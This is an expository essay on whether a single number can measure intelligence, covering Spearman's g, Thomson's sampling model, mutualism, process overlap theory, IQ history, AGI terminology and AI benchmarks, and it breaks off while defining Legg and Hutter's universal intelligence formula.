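# Can one number measure intelligence? General ability, practical competence and wisdom in people and in AI

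## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to answer it

Intelligence, in the everyday sense, is the ability to understand things, learn from experience and work out what to do about a problem. Psychologists have tested it since the early 1900s, and soon noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Some concluded that all the tests draw on a single general ability. AI researchers later borrowed this idea in speaking of "artificial general intelligence", and some now propose single figures for comparing one AI system with another. Critics in both fields object that such figures leave out much of what makes a person competent, let alone wise.

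In a hypothetical case, a gifted mathematician who has come top in every test since primary school inherits the family furniture business, and it closes within three years. She ordered stock based on a sales forecast without asking why the oldest customers had stopped coming, and she didn't notice that the workshop manager, who knew every supplier by name, was about to leave. Her relatives now argue about whether she was ever as intelligent as everyone thought.

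Their argument mixes up three questions. The first is empirical and asks whether a single thing lies behind people's scores on different mental tests. Only data from a great many people can answer that, and one bankrupt furniture shop is almost no evidence either way. The second is conceptual and asks whether the word "intelligence" should cover the skills needed to run a shop. An uncle who calls her unintelligent and a cousin who calls her intelligent but hopeless with people may agree on every fact about her. The third is practical and asks whether a bank can use a test score to decide if it should lend to the next mathematician who wants a business loan. The bank wants a figure that predicts repayment, whether or not that figure should be called a measure of intelligence. Somebody could consistently hold that one general ability lies behind the tests, that "intelligence" should cover more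 than the tests measure, and that the bank should consider neither general ability nor intelligence in this wider sense.

*Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* (Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, 1996), written for the American Psychological Association, contrasts typical test problems with the problems of working life. A typical test problem is set by someone else and clearly worded. It contains all the information the solver needs, and it has one right answer and only one method of reaching it. In working life, somebody has to notice the problem, which is usually vague. Facts are missing, several solutions might do, and the solver needs both experience and a reason to care. The mathematician went wrong mostly before she began calculating, because nobody had given her the question of why the old customers had left. Whether people who are good at the first kind of problem also tend to be good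 at the second is an empirical question, and stating the answer requires the idea of correlation.

### Correlation and prediction

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores go together across a group. It runs from −1 to 1. Knowing someone's score on one test gives their score on the other exactly if *r* is 1, and is no help in guessing it if *r* is 0. A negative value means that high scores on one go with low scores on the other. Values between 0 and 1 are the hardest to picture, and most of the correlations in the debate over intelligence fall there.

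When the second set of scores is an outcome outside the test, such as school grades or job performance, psychologists call the correlation the test's predictive validity. If the predictive validity is 0.30, about 67 in 100 people in the top fifth on the test will be above average on the outcome, compared with about 33 in 100 in the bottom fifth. An employer choosing among thousands of applicants would gain a good deal from such a test, even though a third of the top scorers would end up below average. If business success followed that pattern, many brilliant people would have failed firms, so the mathematician is no more evidence against the tests than a heavy smoker who lives to ninety is evidence against the dangers of tobacco.

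Researchers often square a correlation to get the share of the variation in the outcome that is associated with the test score. Squaring 0.30 gives 9 percent, which sounds negligible but describes the same relationship as the 67 and the 33. Some psychologists call the squared figure misleading.

Predictive validity also depends on who is in the sample. In primary school, IQ correlates with grades at about 0.60 to 0.70, while among graduate students the figure drops to between 0.30 and 0.40. Reasoning has not stopped mattering by then. Many low scorers have left education along the way, so the students who remain differ less from one another on the test, and smaller differences leave less to predict with. (Basketball offers the same effect: height matters enormously for getting into a professional team and much less for who scores most within it.)

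How success is measured also matters. Among salespeople, general mental ability has correlated at about 0.40 with supervisors' ratings but at only 0.04 with actual sales. A manager who wants to know whether ability tests work for sales staff would first have to decide which outcome the company cares about.

### Concept, measure and cause

A school might time its pupils at running, swimming and climbing a rope. If pupils who are quick at one tend to be quick at the others, a teacher could combine the times into a fitness score. Fitness is the concept, and the score is a partial measure of it because it leaves out balance and flexibility. The causes are whatever makes some children faster, such as their hearts, lungs, body weight and hours of practice. The teacher can't tell from the score whether pupils do similarly well across the three activities because of one cause or many.

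The same three things are also distinct for intelligence. Psychologists have never agreed on the concept. Neisser and colleagues, for example, mention a survey in which two dozen prominent theorists gave two dozen somewhat different definitions. In 1923 the experimental psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence by its measure, in a notorious formula: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He was almost apologetic about this definition, though it sounds arrogant out of context. In the longer passage that Elsbeth Stern (2017) reproduces in *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*, he called it narrow, granted that the ordinary meaning is much broader, and wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word.

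Causes are harder still to identify. The general factor, or *g*, which the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904, is a statistical summary of what scores on varied mental tests have in common across a group of people. Psychologists have since described it as a kind of mental energy, a general capacity for abstract reasoning, an index of how fast the nervous system processes information, and just a statistical regularity. All of these descriptions start from the same observation, that the scores correlate.

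Test scores can be correlated only across a group of people. One person's vocabulary and arithmetic scores have no correlation until many other people have taken both tests. Suppose a laboratory could test a thousand exact copies of the mathematician. Apart from slips and guesses, every copy would get the same results, leaving no differences for a factor to summarise. *g* would vanish from the data, although each copy could still prove theorems. So a person has a standing on *g*, higher or lower than that of the others who took the tests, but *g* is not a part inside the person, as a liver is. Likewise, if researchers find a general factor in the scores of fifty AI models, they have learned how those fifty models differ, but not yet what goes on inside any one of them.

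### Binet's test and the IQ scale

The Victorian scientist Francis Galton, the first person who tried to measure intelligence, thought it depended on the sharpness of the senses (Minton, 1998). Alfred Binet, working in Paris with Théodore Simon, took a very different approach. Schools for children who could not keep up were about to open, and somebody had to decide which children belonged in them. Doctors relied on what parents told them, but *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905) warned that parents would distort the truth according to whether they wanted the place. Binet's remedy was a short examination that would establish only the child's present level. He declined to say what had caused a child's backwardness or whether it would last.

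The examination took at most twenty minutes and required no reading or writing. It began with tasks for the lowest level, such as following a lighted match with the eyes or telling a piece of chocolate from a cube of wood of similar size. In harder items, children repeated digits, defined words like "house", or explained how a fly, an ant, a butterfly and a flea are alike.

Binet denied that the scale measured children's intelligence the way a ruler measures length. It only ranked them, which he thought was enough for practical purposes. He also held that the core of intelligence was judgment, "otherwise called good sense, practical sense, initiative", and that memory and the senses mattered little in comparison. As evidence, the paper describes a girl whose memory was far better than her examiners' but whom they still classed as an imbecile, in the terminology of the time. Binet and Simon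 also worded some memory items to tempt children into absurd replies, which they took as a sign of poor judgment. Binet, who devised the tests, thus already shared the complaint that intelligence means more than quickness at set exercises.

The single number came a few years later. Binet had come to compare a child's age with the child's "mental age", meaning the age group whose average score the child had matched, and to take the difference. The German psychologist William Stern divided instead, and the result, multiplied by 100, is the original intelligence quotient:

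IQ = (mental age ÷ actual age) × 100

A six-year-old who scores like an average eight-year-old gets an IQ of 8 ÷ 6 × 100, or 133. The formula fails for adults because average scores level off while age keeps rising. If scores stopped rising at 16, an average 32-year-old would have an IQ of 50. American psychologists under Robert Yerkes therefore dropped the division and compared each person with others of the same age. Test-makers still do this, setting the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. About 95 percent of people score between 70 and 130.

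An IQ score is still a position in a ranking, as Binet's levels were. Someone with an IQ of 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone with 70, any more than a runner who finishes tenth is twice as slow as one who finishes fifth. In the most widely used tests, the overall score is a weighted sum of the results of many subtests, as the 2023 article *William Stern* explains, so it also depends on which subtests the designers choose. Some designers have left out verbal questions because they assume that verbal skill comes largely from schooling, an assumption that *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2026) identifies in its history of the tests. Others include vocabulary. These designers disagree about what intelligence is, and their disagreement affects what the score measures.

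### Language models, benchmarks and "AGI"

Most of the AI systems in the present debate are language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It acquires this skill in pretraining, when developers run it over an enormous body of text, compare its predictions with what actually follows, and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model to make its errors slightly smaller. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argues that next-word prediction is a special case among narrow-sounding tasks, because doing it well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world.

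Further training follows, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers then compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with agreed scoring. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), models had largely mastered the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4, so those tests could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

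OpenAI proposes going back to pretraining for a common measure of general intelligence, which could be based on a model's average error in predicting text. It argues that a model's abilities come mostly from learning to predict, and that later steps such as reinforcement learning draw them out. It wants developers to agree on limits that rest partly on this measure. This answers the practical question, the one the bank faced. OpenAI concedes in the essay that the measure corresponds to no task anyone directly cares about, and its case for using it depends on the claim that new abilities appear when the error falls.

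The term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is older than any of these systems. Its earliest known use is in a 1997 paper on future weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in almost any industrial or military job. They need not be conscious. The term caught on through a later, separate suggestion. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial, and a former colleague, Shane Legg, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that one attraction was the link with psychology's *g* factor. Goertzel also admits that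 the word "general" is a problem, since every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

Generality also differs from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. Musser observes that the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Discussions of AGI often confuse the two properties. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that when Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither named a definition or a test.

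### Six positions and five disputes

People who have thought hard about whether one number can measure intelligence hold, broadly, one of these views:

- Human mental ability has a general core, *g*, which enters into performance on every kind of mental test.
- Intelligence is success at reaching goals across many different environments, and a formula can in principle express how much of it any agent has.
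- Intelligence is a profile of distinct abilities, such as memory and reasoning, which testers can measure one by one and add up.
- Practical, social and emotional competence are forms of intelligence in their own right, and standard tests mostly miss them.
- Practical wisdom, the capacity to judge what is worth doing and act on it, is different from cleverness, which serves good and bad goals alike.
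- No single scale of intelligence exists, for people, animals or machines.

Some of these are compatible, because their holders are answering different questions. They collide on five points where evidence or argument might move someone:

- whether the wider competences predict anything in people's lives that general ability does not;
- whether the abilities of AI systems rise together, as human test scores do;
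- whether AI systems with high scores also show good practical and social judgement;
- whether greater intelligence brings better aims with it;
- whether any one measure can show how dangerous an AI system is.

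## The case for one general factor in human ability, and its rivals

The claim that human ability has a general core goes back to a 1904 paper by Spearman. He tested the twenty-four oldest pupils at a village school in Berkshire on how finely they could tell apart tones, shades and weights. Teachers ranked the same children for cleverness in lessons. To rank them for common sense outside school, Spearman asked the oldest girl to name the sharpest of her comrades, then the sharpest of the rest, and so on. The second-oldest girl came in to do the same as the first left his house, so neither knew beforehand what he wanted.

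Children who ranked high on one measure tended to rank high on the others. Spearman found the same pattern at a school that prepared boys for Harrow, where he compared marks in classics, French, English and mathematics with musical talent and an ear for pitch. All fifteen correlations among the six measures were positive. The boys' ear for pitch even correlated more strongly with their classics marks (0.66) than with their musical talent (0.40). Psychologists now call this pattern, in which scores on almost all mental tests correlate positively, the positive manifold. Hardly anyone disputes that it exists, but researchers have argued since 1904 about what produces it.

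Spearman also saw that unreliable measurement makes correlations look weaker than they are. If a teacher's ranking changes from week to week, it can't agree closely with anything else. He therefore divided each observed correlation by a figure for how consistent the two measures were. He tested the method with target shooting, in which a man and a woman fired at the same series of numbered bands. Their hits correlated at only 0.52 because both often missed. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives about 1, the correct correlation for two people aiming at the same bands.

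When Spearman applied this correction to the village children, general intelligence correlated with common sense at 0.98 and, by one formula, with general sharpness of the senses at 1.01. No true correlation can exceed 1, which shows how rough such corrections are with only twenty-four children. He concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", but left open what it was. Much of the later dispute is about whether it is one function or a group.

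### How a single factor produces a table of correlations

In Spearman's theory, each test score has two parts. One reflects *g*, which is common to all tests, and the other reflects an ability specific to that test, along with error. A test's factor loading is its correlation with *g*, from 0 for an unrelated test to 1 for a perfect measure. If two tests have nothing in common except *g*, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings.

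Suppose that vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7, picture puzzles 0.6 and memory for digits 0.5. Vocabulary and arithmetic must then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Multiplying the loadings of each other pair of tests gives the rest of the table.

| | Arithmetic (0.7) | Puzzles (0.6) | Digits (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic (0.7) | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
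| Puzzles (0.6) | | | 0.30 |

A researcher would start with the correlations and know nothing of the loadings. But the table has a giveaway. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives two correlations to multiply:

- vocabulary–arithmetic and puzzles–digits: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- vocabulary–puzzles and arithmetic–digits: 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- vocabulary–digits and arithmetic–puzzles: 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

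The products are equal because each contains all four loadings once, and 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 is 0.168. Spearman later made this equality the formal test of his theory, known as the tetrad test after the Greek for a group of four. A table that passes can also be used to calculate the loadings. For example, multiplying vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and puzzles, then dividing by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles, gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42, or 0.64. The square root of 0.64 is 0.8, which is vocabulary's loading.

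Squaring the four loadings gives the share of the variation in each test that goes with *g*, which is 64, 49, 36 and 25 percent, or 43.5 percent on average. So *g* is the largest single influence on these scores but accounts for less than half of the differences among people. In real test batteries, the average is usually between 40 and 50 percent.

Real tables never fit so exactly. In Spearman's data the three products for the four school subjects are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. He attributed small departures to chance, but he had noticed one kind that persisted. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, what the Latin pair had in common correlated only 0.86 with what the French pair had in common. The two Latin exercises therefore shared a skill in Latin beyond *g*. As researchers collected larger batteries, they found many such clusters, among verbal tests, number tests and tests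 of spatial imagination. Spearman's original theory, that tests have only *g* in common, was wrong.

### Separate abilities and the return of *g*

In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone made the clusters central to his account of ability. He had worked out a way to extract several factors at once from a table of correlations. Many different sets of factors can reproduce the same correlations, just as a surveyor can describe one field with grids set at different angles. Thurstone chose the set in which each test loaded heavily on one factor and hardly at all on the others. This gave him seven "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, number, spatial ability and memory, which he at first took to be independent.

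They were not. People with strong verbal ability tended to have strong number ability too, and Thurstone came to accept correlated factors. The correlations between these factors can themselves be analysed to find a more general factor, *g*. Thurstone's abilities and Spearman's *g* therefore describe the same scores at two levels. If verbal ability correlates at 0.56 with number ability and 0.48 with spatial ability, and number and spatial ability correlate at 0.42, the arithmetic above gives verbal, number and spatial ability loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on *g*. A spelling test that loads 0.9 on verbal ability then has a *g* loading of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

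Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, divided general ability into fluid and crystallized ability. Fluid ability is the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems without relying on prior knowledge. Crystallized ability is acquired knowledge and the skill to use it, such as vocabulary. In Cattell's "investment" theory, people build up crystallized ability by applying fluid ability to learning. The distinction has lasted better than the theory. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) point out that Cattell's student John Horn acknowledged that research had repeatedly contradicted one of the theory's chief predictions, that genes influence fluid ability more than crystallized ability.

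John Carroll brought these schemes together in 1993 by reanalysing more than 460 sets of test data with the same method. He found three levels of ability. Narrow abilities, such as spelling or speed at simple sums, were at the bottom. Several broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, crystallized knowledge, memory and processing speed, were in the middle, and *g* was at the top. Test designers later merged Carroll's scheme with Cattell and Horn's into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which keeps *g* at the top in most versions, although Horn never accepted it there.

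*Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) extracted a general factor from each of three separately designed test batteries and found that the three factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. Cattell and Horn had good reason to doubt *g*, because if it is only what a particular set of tests has in common, a different set should give a different *g*. The batteries did differ in content, with one leaning towards verbal knowledge and inductive reasoning and another towards spatial patterns. They contained 42 tests in all, taken by 436 adults, mostly twins brought up apart and their relatives and spouses.

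Johnson and colleagues repeated the work in *Still just 1 g* (2008) with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries that contained few verbal tests and many tests of perception and dexterity. Nearly all the correlations between general factors were at least 0.95. The exceptions, the lowest of which was 0.77, involved Cattell's Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar pattern puzzles and so partly measures skill at that kind of puzzle. *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests* (Floyd, 2013) also found strong correlations between the general factors from six tests given to children and adolescents.

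Spearman called this "the indifference of the indicator". The content of a test doesn't matter for measuring *g*, as long as the test correlates with *g* and is combined with enough others to cancel out its peculiarities. A tester could ask about synonyms, family trees or folded paper and rank people in much the same order. Some tests are still better indicators than others. In the 2004 data, a test of working out family relationships had a loading of 0.85 and the three vocabulary tests had loadings slightly above 0.80, but a test of tracing a path through dots had a loading of only 0.31.

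Other abilities still matter. Johnson and colleagues estimate that *g* accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability, and they warn against treating the rest as noise, because different test batteries detect the same specific abilities. Those abilities might matter a good deal to someone hiring an air traffic controller.

Defenders of *g* often go further and identify it with intelligence. The best-known definition of intelligence comes from a statement by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, which 52 researchers signed and a journal reprinted in 1997. It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. The statement contrasts this capability with book learning and a knack for taking tests. Agreement between test batteries can't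 establish that *g* is intelligence in this sense. Gottfredson herself grants, in a chapter on the value of intelligence, that high correlations among tests don't show what any of them measures, because they might all be mistaken in the same way. To show what they measure, she needs evidence from outside the tests, such as the relation of *g* to performance at work.

### Thomson's dice

Even if *g* is the same in every good battery, there need not be one thing behind it. Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, showed this with dice. In the experiment reported in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916), each die stood for some small influence on performance. A "test" was the total of a selection of dice, and one throw of all 145 dice gave a "boy" his scores on ten tests. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none counted towards more than five. Thomson and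 his students made 36 throws, one for each boy in an imaginary class, and calculated the correlations between the tests. The results passed Spearman's test for a general factor, though Thomson had designed the experiment to have none. He estimated that it would take well over a thousand real subjects even to begin to distinguish his table of correlations from one with a true general factor.

Two totals correlate because they share dice. If one test uses 20 dice, another uses 21 and they have five in common, their correlation is 5 ÷ √(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson had chosen the overlaps by hand. In his later theory, they arise by chance, because the mind contains a great many small independent processes and each test draws on a random sample of them.

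Suppose there are 1,000 such processes, and vocabulary draws on 640 of them and arithmetic on 490. Because the samples are random, about 49 percent of the processes that vocabulary uses, or 314, will also serve arithmetic. The expected correlation is 314 ÷ √(640 × 490), or 0.56. In general, it is the square root of the product of the two shares. If puzzles draw on 36 percent of the processes and digit memory on 25 percent, the six expected correlations are 0.56, 0.48, 0.40, 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30, the same as in the table that *g* produced. Vocabulary's apparent loading of 0.8 on a general factor is, in this model, the square root of 0.64, the share of the processes that the vocabulary test uses.

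Thomson's theory also predicts the agreement between batteries. Tests in different batteries would draw on the same pool, so they would correlate by the same rule as tests within one battery, and the general factors would coincide. The correlations of 0.99 and 1.00 refute the idea that each battery produces its own *g*, but they don't help decide between Spearman and Thomson.

Thomson wrote that the mathematics left open whether general ability exists, and that nobody should conclude it is a fiction. Arthur Jensen, the most prominent later defender of *g*, and Hans Eysenck tried to settle the question with other kinds of evidence. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues summarise Jensen and Eysenck's objections to Thomson in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. Some very narrow tests have high *g* loadings, though a narrow test should sample few processes. Visual scanning and memory scanning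 seem to have little in common, yet they correlate strongly, whereas repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage also sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, which is hard to explain if every ability draws on a large random share of the same processes.

These objections count against a crude version of the theory, which assumes that a test that looks narrow uses few processes. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived Thomson's theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* and argued that it can compete on equal terms with Spearman's. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, concludes that the two theories are statistically indistinguishable, although they give radically different pictures of how the brain works. Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, points to the statistical equivalence and considers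 Thomson's theory merely a restatement of Spearman's from a different starting point. That is nearly right mathematically, but the theories differ in more than wording, because a neuroscientist looking for the basis of *g* would search for one property of the brain on Spearman's account and thousands on Thomson's.

### Abilities that help one another grow

Thomson's processes are fixed and independent. Van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that abilities begin independent and become correlated because they help one another develop. A child with a better short-term memory picks up better ways of working, which in turn make short-term memory more efficient. They compare abilities to the features of a lake. A lake with clear water may also have more plants and more kinds of fish, because these features sustain one another. A statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality,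 but no biologist would look for a single substance that causes it.

The model, which they call mutualism, borrows an equation from the study of animal populations:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The left side is the rate at which ability *i* is growing, and xᵢ is its present level. The first term on the right is how the ability would grow without help from the others. This growth starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling Kᵢ, which depends on resources such as the speed and size of the relevant brain systems, and aᵢ sets its pace. The second term adds up the help from all the other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* contributes to the growth of ability *i*.

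Growth stops when the right side equals zero, and that happens when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

So an ability ends up above its own ceiling by an amount that depends on the levels of the others. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each, drawing every ceiling independently so that no common cause raised all of a person's ceilings. The abilities did not correlate when every M was zero, but when every M was 0.05, they correlated at about 0.5 and a single general factor fitted the data well.

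Solving the sixteen equations together gives each final level as (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all sixteen ceilings) ÷ 1.05. The same sum appears in every ability's final level, which is enough to produce correlations of 0.51. The sum is not a cause in Spearman's sense, because one person may have a high total from an exceptional memory, another from exceptional language, and a third because nothing is particularly weak.

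The simulation can also produce broad abilities beneath *g* if the researchers make abilities help one another more within groups than between them. It still works if some abilities hinder one another. But a model with a separate number for every pair of abilities could fit almost anything. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that experiments could determine many of the numbers. For instance, if training someone's short-term memory improves their arithmetic, the corresponding M should be positive.

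### Process overlap

In 2016 Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, which keeps Thomson's idea that tests share processes but drops his assumption that tests sample those processes at random. A verbal reasoning test needs some processes specific to language, and a spatial test needs some specific to space. Both also need executive processes, such as holding information in mind, ignoring distractions and switching between steps. Scores on different tests correlate because so many tests need these executive processes.

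The theory also treats executive processes as a bottleneck. In Thomson's model strengths add up, so a person can make up for a weak process with a strong one. Kovacs and Conway instead multiply the chances of success on each process. Suppose a boy has a 50 percent chance of keeping all the parts of a verbal puzzle in mind and, if he does, a 90 percent chance of handling the language. His chance of solving it is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent. Perfect command of the language would raise that only to 50 percent, while a 90 percent chance of keeping the parts in mind would raise it to 81 percent. A person with weak executive processes will do poorly at tests of many kinds, even if their other abilities are strong. The theory therefore predicts that tests correlate more strongly among low scorers, and that fluid reasoning, which depends most on executive processes, is most closely related to *g*.

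A sceptic might reply that if attention and working memory enter into nearly every test, they are *g* under another name. Kovacs and Conway answer that there are several executive processes, that different tests use different combinations of them, and that no single process is used in all the tests. Researchers could still find that these processes all depend on one underlying capacity, in which case process overlap theory would be hard to distinguish from Spearman's.

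### Gould's charge of reification

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on *g* in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). The book is mostly about the use of tests to rank peoples, but in the chapter on factor analysis Gould separately accuses believers in *g* of reification, that is, of calculating a summary of some correlations, naming it, and then treating it as a thing in the head. He argued that many quantities correlate without a shared cause, for instance because they all happen to rise over the same ten years. He also argued that *g* depends on a choice of axes, since Thurstone had shown that another choice, equally good mathematically, makes it disappear.

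Carroll replied in a 1995 review that Gould had misunderstood what happens when the axes move. Placing them where Thurstone preferred does remove *g* from the first set of factors, but those factors correlate, and analysing their correlations makes *g* reappear. Jensen had already answered the broader charge in 1982, arguing that sciences regularly propose quantities that nobody can observe directly to explain what they do observe, and that proposing such a quantity doesn't mean mistaking it for an object. He later called *g* a "distillate" of performance on many tests.

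Carroll had the stronger argument about axes, because the positive correlations remain wherever a researcher places the general factor. Gould had the stronger argument about causes, though Thomson had made it 65 years earlier with better evidence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which extends the debate to AI benchmarks, separates two claims that tend to be confused because both are called *g*. Psychometric *g* is the statistical regularity, and psychological *g* is a capacity that causes it. Gould's charge is fair against anyone who offers evidence for the regularity as proof of the capacity, but many supporters of testing don't do this. Humphreys (1994), for example, thought that intelligence tests estimate a general factor that may be no more than "a mathematical dimension", and preferred to write "general factor" because *g* still had unwanted associations with Spearman's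 later talk of mental energy.

### Evidence that might separate the models

The correlations fit all of these accounts, so choosing between them requires other evidence, most obviously from the brain. Van der Maas and colleagues say that the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with *g*. Researchers have tried brain size, the speed of nerve signals, reaction time and the brain's use of glucose. Each is somewhat related to test scores, but none is accepted as the single cause of *g*. This is only modest evidence against a simple version of psychological *g*, because brain measurements are crude and a general property of the brain might be real without being anything these methods measure.

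Brain damage is more informative about Thomson's theory than about Spearman's. Mutualism can easily explain an injury that removes one ability and leaves others intact, because it holds that abilities help one another during childhood and need not share any mechanisms in the adult. Process overlap theory predicts that damage to language areas will have narrow effects and damage to executive processes will have broad ones.

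Twin studies put the heritability of *g* (the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences) between 0.5 and 0.8. A single cause could explain this, but so could the mutualism model. If separate sets of genes influence each of the model's sixteen ceilings, the sum of the ceilings is heritable too, without any gene or brain property for the total. The tendency of tests with higher *g* loadings to be more heritable is harder to explain with the model. To reproduce it, van der Maas and colleagues had to let the genetic influences on different ceilings correlate slightly, at between 0.01 and 0.09. This is a small concession to Spearman, because a general biological cause would also make the ceilings correlate.

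In large CHC studies, the broad factor for fluid reasoning is often indistinguishable from *g*, yet individual tests of vocabulary and general knowledge usually have higher *g* loadings than reasoning puzzles do. Raven's matrices, a well-known test of abstract reasoning, had a loading of only 0.67 in the 2004 data. To explain this pattern, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) suggest in *More than "just 1 g"?* that there are two general factors. In their account, one is associated with fluid reasoning and causes performance, but each puzzle measures only part of it, which lowers the puzzles' individual loadings. The other is associated with knowledge and is only a summary of many influences, as in mutualism.

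In data from four large studies, they found that genetic influences bypassing the causal factor affected scores on knowledge tests more strongly than on reasoning tests. They describe the effect as weak, and it depends on how they sorted tests into knowledge and reasoning. The proposal comes from one group, and others need to test it. Still, a mixed answer wouldn't be surprising. Van der Maas and colleagues had allowed that a full explanation might need elements of *g*, sampling and mutualism.

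Training should help distinguish the models, because it changes one ability and lets researchers see whether others change too. Courses in working memory have mostly improved performance on tasks like the ones people practised and done little for reasoning. This would be surprising if working memory were *g* or caused it. Mutualism does not necessarily predict that gains will spread. In its equations, an ability's final level depends on the ceilings and the amount of mutual help, not on its earlier level, so a course that raises a score without raising the ceiling should produce a gain that fades. If the course did raise one ceiling, the simulated values imply that each of the other fifteen abilities would rise by about a sixth as much as the trained one, which a small study could easily miss. The usual result is therefore a problem for anyone who equates *g* with a trainable skill, which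 Spearman never did, but it is compatible with mutualism.

The best evidence for mutualism comes from child development. If abilities start out independent, there should be little general factor in infancy, and early scores should be poor predictors of later ones. In a 1949 study by the psychologist Nancy Bayley, scores from the first three years had essentially no correlation with scores at 18, whereas scores between 11 and 18 agreed closely. Later studies have also found abilities that reinforce each other over time, such as vocabulary and reading. Neither finding is decisive. Tests for babies involve a lot of looking, reaching and grasping, so they may fail to predict adult scores because they measure something else, and abilities could reinforce one another even if they also shared a general cause. A strong general factor in infants, however, would be a serious problem for mutualism.

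### Whether to call it intelligence

If Spearman's successors are right that one capacity causes the correlations, it makes sense to call that capacity intelligence, or at least its core, and to treat a test score as an imperfect measure of it. On Thomson's model, a high *g* means that a large share of a person's mental processes work well. "Mental capacity" would be a fair name for that total, as long as nobody mistook it for a single skill. In process overlap theory, *g* summarizes how much a few shared bottlenecks hold people back, and someone trying to understand a particular child would learn more from the child's separate abilities.

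Mutualists disagree about the word "intelligence", or at least have described their position on it differently over time. In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues accepted "general intelligence" as a name for the positive manifold and *g* as a tool for prediction, so long as nobody took it for an explanation. In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) defend a version of Edwin Boring's 1923 definition. They argue that if *g* is an index with no causal role, looking for it in the brain or the genes is useless, much as it would be useless to look for the cost of living in a shop.

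The choice of model also affects what it means to call two people equally intelligent. Suppose both score 120. If a single capacity lies behind *g*, they have about the same amount of it, and any other differences between them are in narrower abilities. If mutualism is right, one may have reached 120 through an excellent memory and the other through a gift for language, with no shared capacity behind the two scores.

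## Intelligence as success at goals across many environments

Psychologists find *g* by comparing people with one another, so it can't be used to measure one agent on its own, or to compare a person with a fly or a chess program. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a scale that would cover all of these. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and computer scientists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

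An agent, here, is anything that acts and receives information. The measure does not depend on what the agent is made of or how it works inside. Legg and Hutter treat understanding and consciousness the same way. They see no reason to count either one if it doesn't improve performance in any environment, and any improvement it does bring will already raise the agent's score.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

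At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Rewards let a tester set a goal without using language, as a dog trainer does with biscuits. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head. An intelligent player who kept guessing wrong would suspect that the coins were biased and change strategy.

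The formula adds up the agent's success in every environment and gives simple environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
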